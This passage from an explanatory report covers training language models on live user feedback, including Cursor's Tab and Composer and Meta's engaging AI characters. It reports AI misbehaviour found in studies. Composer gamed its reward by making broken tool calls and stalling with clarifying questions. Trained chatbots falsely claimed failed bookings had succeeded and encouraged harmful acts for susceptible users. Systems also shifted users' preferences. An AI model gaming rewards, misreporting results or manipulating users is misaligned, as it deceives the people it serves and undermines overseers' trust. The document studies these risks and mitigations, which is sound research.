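Most of the improvement came from training on GPT-4's answers, which both datasets contain. Phi 3 gained 10.6 points from WildFeedback but would have gained 8.2 without users' complaints, and Qwen 2 did slightly better without them. When each model wrote its own training answers, all three scored 1.3 to 4.3 points higher with WildFeedback than with UltraFeedback. The complaints may not explain this difference, because WildFeedback also uses real users' requests, which tend to be longer than UltraFeedback's.

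The researchers also tested the models on 540 requests from people whose conversations they had kept out of training. Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback beat the UltraFeedback version on 45.5% of them and lost on 38.8%. Its share of wins rose to 50.8% when the judge, again GPT-4, had a checklist of what the user wanted. The researchers had chosen requests that reflected typical preferences, so these results show little about how well the model serves people with unusual ones.

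### Useful to one user, noisy for everyone

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) separated the effect of the complaints from the effect of a stronger model's answers. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to WildChat requests and trained Vicuna-7B, an older small model, on those answers. The table shows Vicuna's scores on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and WildBench, which has longer requests from real users.

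| Training answers | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Answers rewritten to address the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the content of the complaints improved performance on short questions but reduced it on long ones. The drop on WildBench also appeared with a second model and with conversations from Chatbot Arena. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear about what the user wants, so a model trained to infer unspoken wishes follows them less closely.

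*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives an example of how this could happen. A user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. If a developer trains a model on the original request paired with a vegan recipe, the model learns to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. In a sample of real complaints, a language model judged that only 47.9% should change the answer for everyone who asked the same question.

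Deciding what counts as feedback is also hard. Liu and colleagues, who included rephrased requests and requests for more information, found feedback in 30 of 34 second messages they labelled by hand in WildChat. Shi and colleagues found it in only about 13% of WildChat's longer conversations. *UPSHIFT* (2026) points out that a follow-up may just move the task forward, or the user's goal may have changed. Automatic detection adds further errors. In Liu and colleagues' test on fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback.

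Praise can be misleading too. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised chatbots for answering harmful requests that the chatbots should have refused. A model trained to repeat whatever earned praise would learn to answer such requests.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues defend the value of feedback. They planted errors in good answers to technical questions, such as a reversed condition in a piece of code, and asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the answers. It fixed 86.3% of the errors without help and 95.6% when a simulated user explained the fix. When only the version with feedback fixed the error, a stronger Gemini model acting as judge preferred that version just 54.6% of the time. If GPT-4 overlooks fixes in a similar way, Liu and colleagues' study, which used it to score answers, may have understated the benefit of feedback. But this experiment tested whether a comment helps repair one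 answer, not whether training on the comment would improve answers for other people.

Developers also have to interpret silence. *WildFeedback* uses written complaints, but companies can also record actions such as copying an answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates whether users like an answer from whether they act on it. Suppose 60% of users like a factual answer and half of those copy it, while 90% like a piece of friendly conversation and 5% of those copy it. The copying rates are

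0.60 × 0.50 = 30% and 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%

A model trained on copying alone would treat the less popular answer as far better.

### When should Cursor show a suggestion?

Silence is less of a problem for Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts it by pressing Tab or rejects it by doing something else. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how Cursor trains the model on these responses. The service handles over 400 million requests a day.

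In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, so the model should show it, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. If an acceptance adds a to the reward and a rejection subtracts b, the threshold is b / (a + b). With a reward of 0.25 for an acceptance and a penalty of 0.75 for a rejection, the threshold would be 75%. Cursor has to decide how annoying a bad suggestion is compared with how useful a good one is, because the record of acceptances and rejections doesn't contain that information. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and whether it leads to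 edits elsewhere in the code.

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. The model varies its behaviour somewhat at random, and training makes actions more likely if they earned a high reward and less likely if they earned a low one. The calculation requires users' responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each update before it can collect data for the next. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

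The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before. For the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions changed by a factor of

0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01

Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 250, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 253, so rejections would fall from 750 to 537. This helps anyone who finds wrong suggestions distracting. It doesn't show that the accepted code was any better, because a programmer can accept a suggestion and find a bug in it a week later.

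### Rewards without useful work

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes similar training for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, converts their responses into rewards and updates the model. It releases the new version if automated tests show no serious decline. The cycle takes about five hours.

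Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor didn't publish sample sizes or margins of error. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure than whether the user accepts it, because the user has had some time to find faults, but that time was short because feedback usually arrived within an hour.

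During training, Composer also found ways to earn a better reward without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Suppose success earns 1 point, failure costs 1 point, and the agent has a 20% chance of completing a task. Trying earns

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 points

on average, while a broken call earns 0 because Cursor throws the example away. Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

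Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. Giving 0 for doing nothing works for Tab, where an unwanted suggestion interrupts someone who is already typing, but it works badly for an agent whose user is waiting for it to do something.

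Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks more likely but harder to get away with, because people trying to finish their work will object. This is plausible for a missing edit, which is easy to see, but less reassuring for a hidden security flaw that users accept. Cursor was preparing for agents that work for hours before anyone checks them, which would give it less feedback but let users judge a finished result.

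Later data on Cursor's users won't simply continue these trends. SpaceX finished buying the company for $60 billion on 14 August 2026, according to *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). By 30 November the product was called Grok Build. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Grok Build kept the software that runs Cursor's agent, while *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) described a rebuilt agent design.

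### Favouring users who are easy to please

A model trained on users' reactions can raise its score by giving better answers or by learning which users will reward bad ones. Imagine two programmers who use Cursor Tab. One reads every suggestion and would accept a doubtful edit 10% of the time. The other presses Tab out of habit and would accept it 60% of the time. If the model should show an edit only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, and it can tell the two programmers apart, it should hide the edit from the first and show it to the second. The second programmer then gets more doubtful code and supplies more of the acceptances used in the next round of training. Cursor has not reported this happening, but its basic reward would encourage it.

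*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied the general problem by training Llama 3 on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave it high ratings when it agreed. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

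The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The trained chatbot learned to encourage those users and behaved normally with most people. To see why this earns the most reward, suppose each user gives 1 point for the kind of answer they like and −1 for the other kind. If the chatbot had to treat 100 users alike, honest advice would earn 98 − 2 = 96 points and encouragement would earn −96. But it can earn 100 by giving honest advice to 98 users and encouragement to the other two.

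These results show what such training can do, but they don't measure how often it happens in real products. The simulated users were cruder than real ones, and the descriptions of vulnerable users hinted that those users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real vulnerability may be harder to detect, though a chatbot that remembers months of conversations has more evidence of it. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o shows that real users' feedback can also encourage flattery.

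Engagement is another measure that a company can increase without helping people. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to be more engaging. Seven of the eight models Meta released between July 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The best result was a 19.4% rise in how deeply people engaged. Meta found users' reactions noisy and relied mainly on trained annotators' choices between answers. It also predicted whether someone would give a thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes, but used those predictions only to select training examples. That reduces the influence of careless clicks, but the goal was still engagement. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial suggests that a week may be too short even to show that people will stay engaged.

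### Which version of a person should the system satisfy?

A system can also score better by changing what its users want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this mathematically. Standard training assumes that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores everything the system does. In the paper's model, a person can have several reward functions over time, and the system's actions affect which one the person has next.

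They give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his original preferences. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who would score the same action +100. Suppose that doing nothing always scores 0 and that the system acts twice. Let R₀ be Bob's reward function before the first action, R₁ the one he has between the two actions and R₂ the one he has at the end. A developer could add up the scores in three ways:

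- initial preferences: R₀(first action) + R₀(second action)
- current preferences: R₀(first action) + R₁(second action)
- final preferences: R₂(first action) + R₂(second action)

| Plan | Initial | Current | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing twice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Show conspiracy theories twice | −200 | 0 | +200 |

The system should leave Bob alone if judged by his initial preferences and convert him if judged by his final ones. His current preferences produce a tie, because the second score (+100) cancels the first (−100). A third conspiracy theory would add another +100 and break the tie in favor of converting him. If the system acts only once, the total is −100 under his current preferences and +100 under his final ones. The recommended action depends on which of Bob's preferences count and how far ahead the system plans.

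Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods make this choice implicitly. Recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time roughly use current preferences. Standard preference fine-tuning resembles using final preferences, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Training over many turns against a reward model fitted beforehand resembles using initial preferences.

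A system trained to satisfy people's initial preferences gains nothing by making them easier to satisfy later. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the system would try to keep him one, even if he later has doubts. Following initial preferences can also make someone miserable. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

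We can't tell from the scores alone which preferences should take priority. If the action were taking Bob for a run, which he hates at first and comes to love, the scores could be exactly the same as in the conspiracy example, yet many people would now side with his final preferences. The two cases differ in how Bob came to change his mind and whether the change was good for him, which the scores don't measure.

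### Delayed outcomes, held-out users and limits on influence

Waiting longer before scoring an action helps when the action's harm eventually shows. Suppose a misleading headline earns 2 points today but loses the reader's trust, so later visits earn nothing, while an honest headline earns 1 point per visit. The misleading headline leads 2 to 1 after one visit, but the honest one leads 3 to 2 after three. In Bob's case, waiting instead encourages influence, which becomes worthwhile only at the third step. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no time span removes every incentive for harmful influence. Delayed outcomes are most useful when they don't depend on the user's opinion. For a coding agent, a developer could count security flaws or failed tests a month later.

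Shi and colleagues tested on people whose data wasn't used in training, which shows whether a model has learned something that applies beyond its original users. This doesn't protect against a weakness that the test users share, such as a liking for flattery. The average result can also hide harm to a few vulnerable users, so a developer would have to identify those users and examine their results separately.

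Carroll and colleagues also consider limiting influence directly. Under their strictest rule, a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. This protects Bob from conspiracy theories but rules out taking him for a run, because Bob originally objects to it. A weaker rule lets the system act as long as the person's preferences develop as they would have without it. That prevents a tutor from helping a student become interested in mathematics, and it requires the developer to know how the student would otherwise have changed. A company could reasonably apply strict limits to subjects such as politics and self-harm, where unwanted influence does the most damage, and looser limits elsewhere.

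Changes to the training data have had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples, which improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Having another language model remove problematic conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a language model repeatedly reads samples of the answers during training and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. In counselling and creative writing, this allowed longer training and produced better results on outside tests, whereas training on the reward model alone eventually made those results worse. This method could catch new bad habits sooner than a fixed list of rules, but only if the language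 model recognises them as bad.

To find out whether live training is changing users' standards, a developer could keep a random group of users on a frozen model for several months while the rest use the live-trained one. Both groups would then judge the same saved answers, some with planted errors or empty praise. If users of the live-trained model accepted more of the flawed answers, the training would have made them easier to please. The developer would need to include people who had stopped using the product, since they may be the most demanding.
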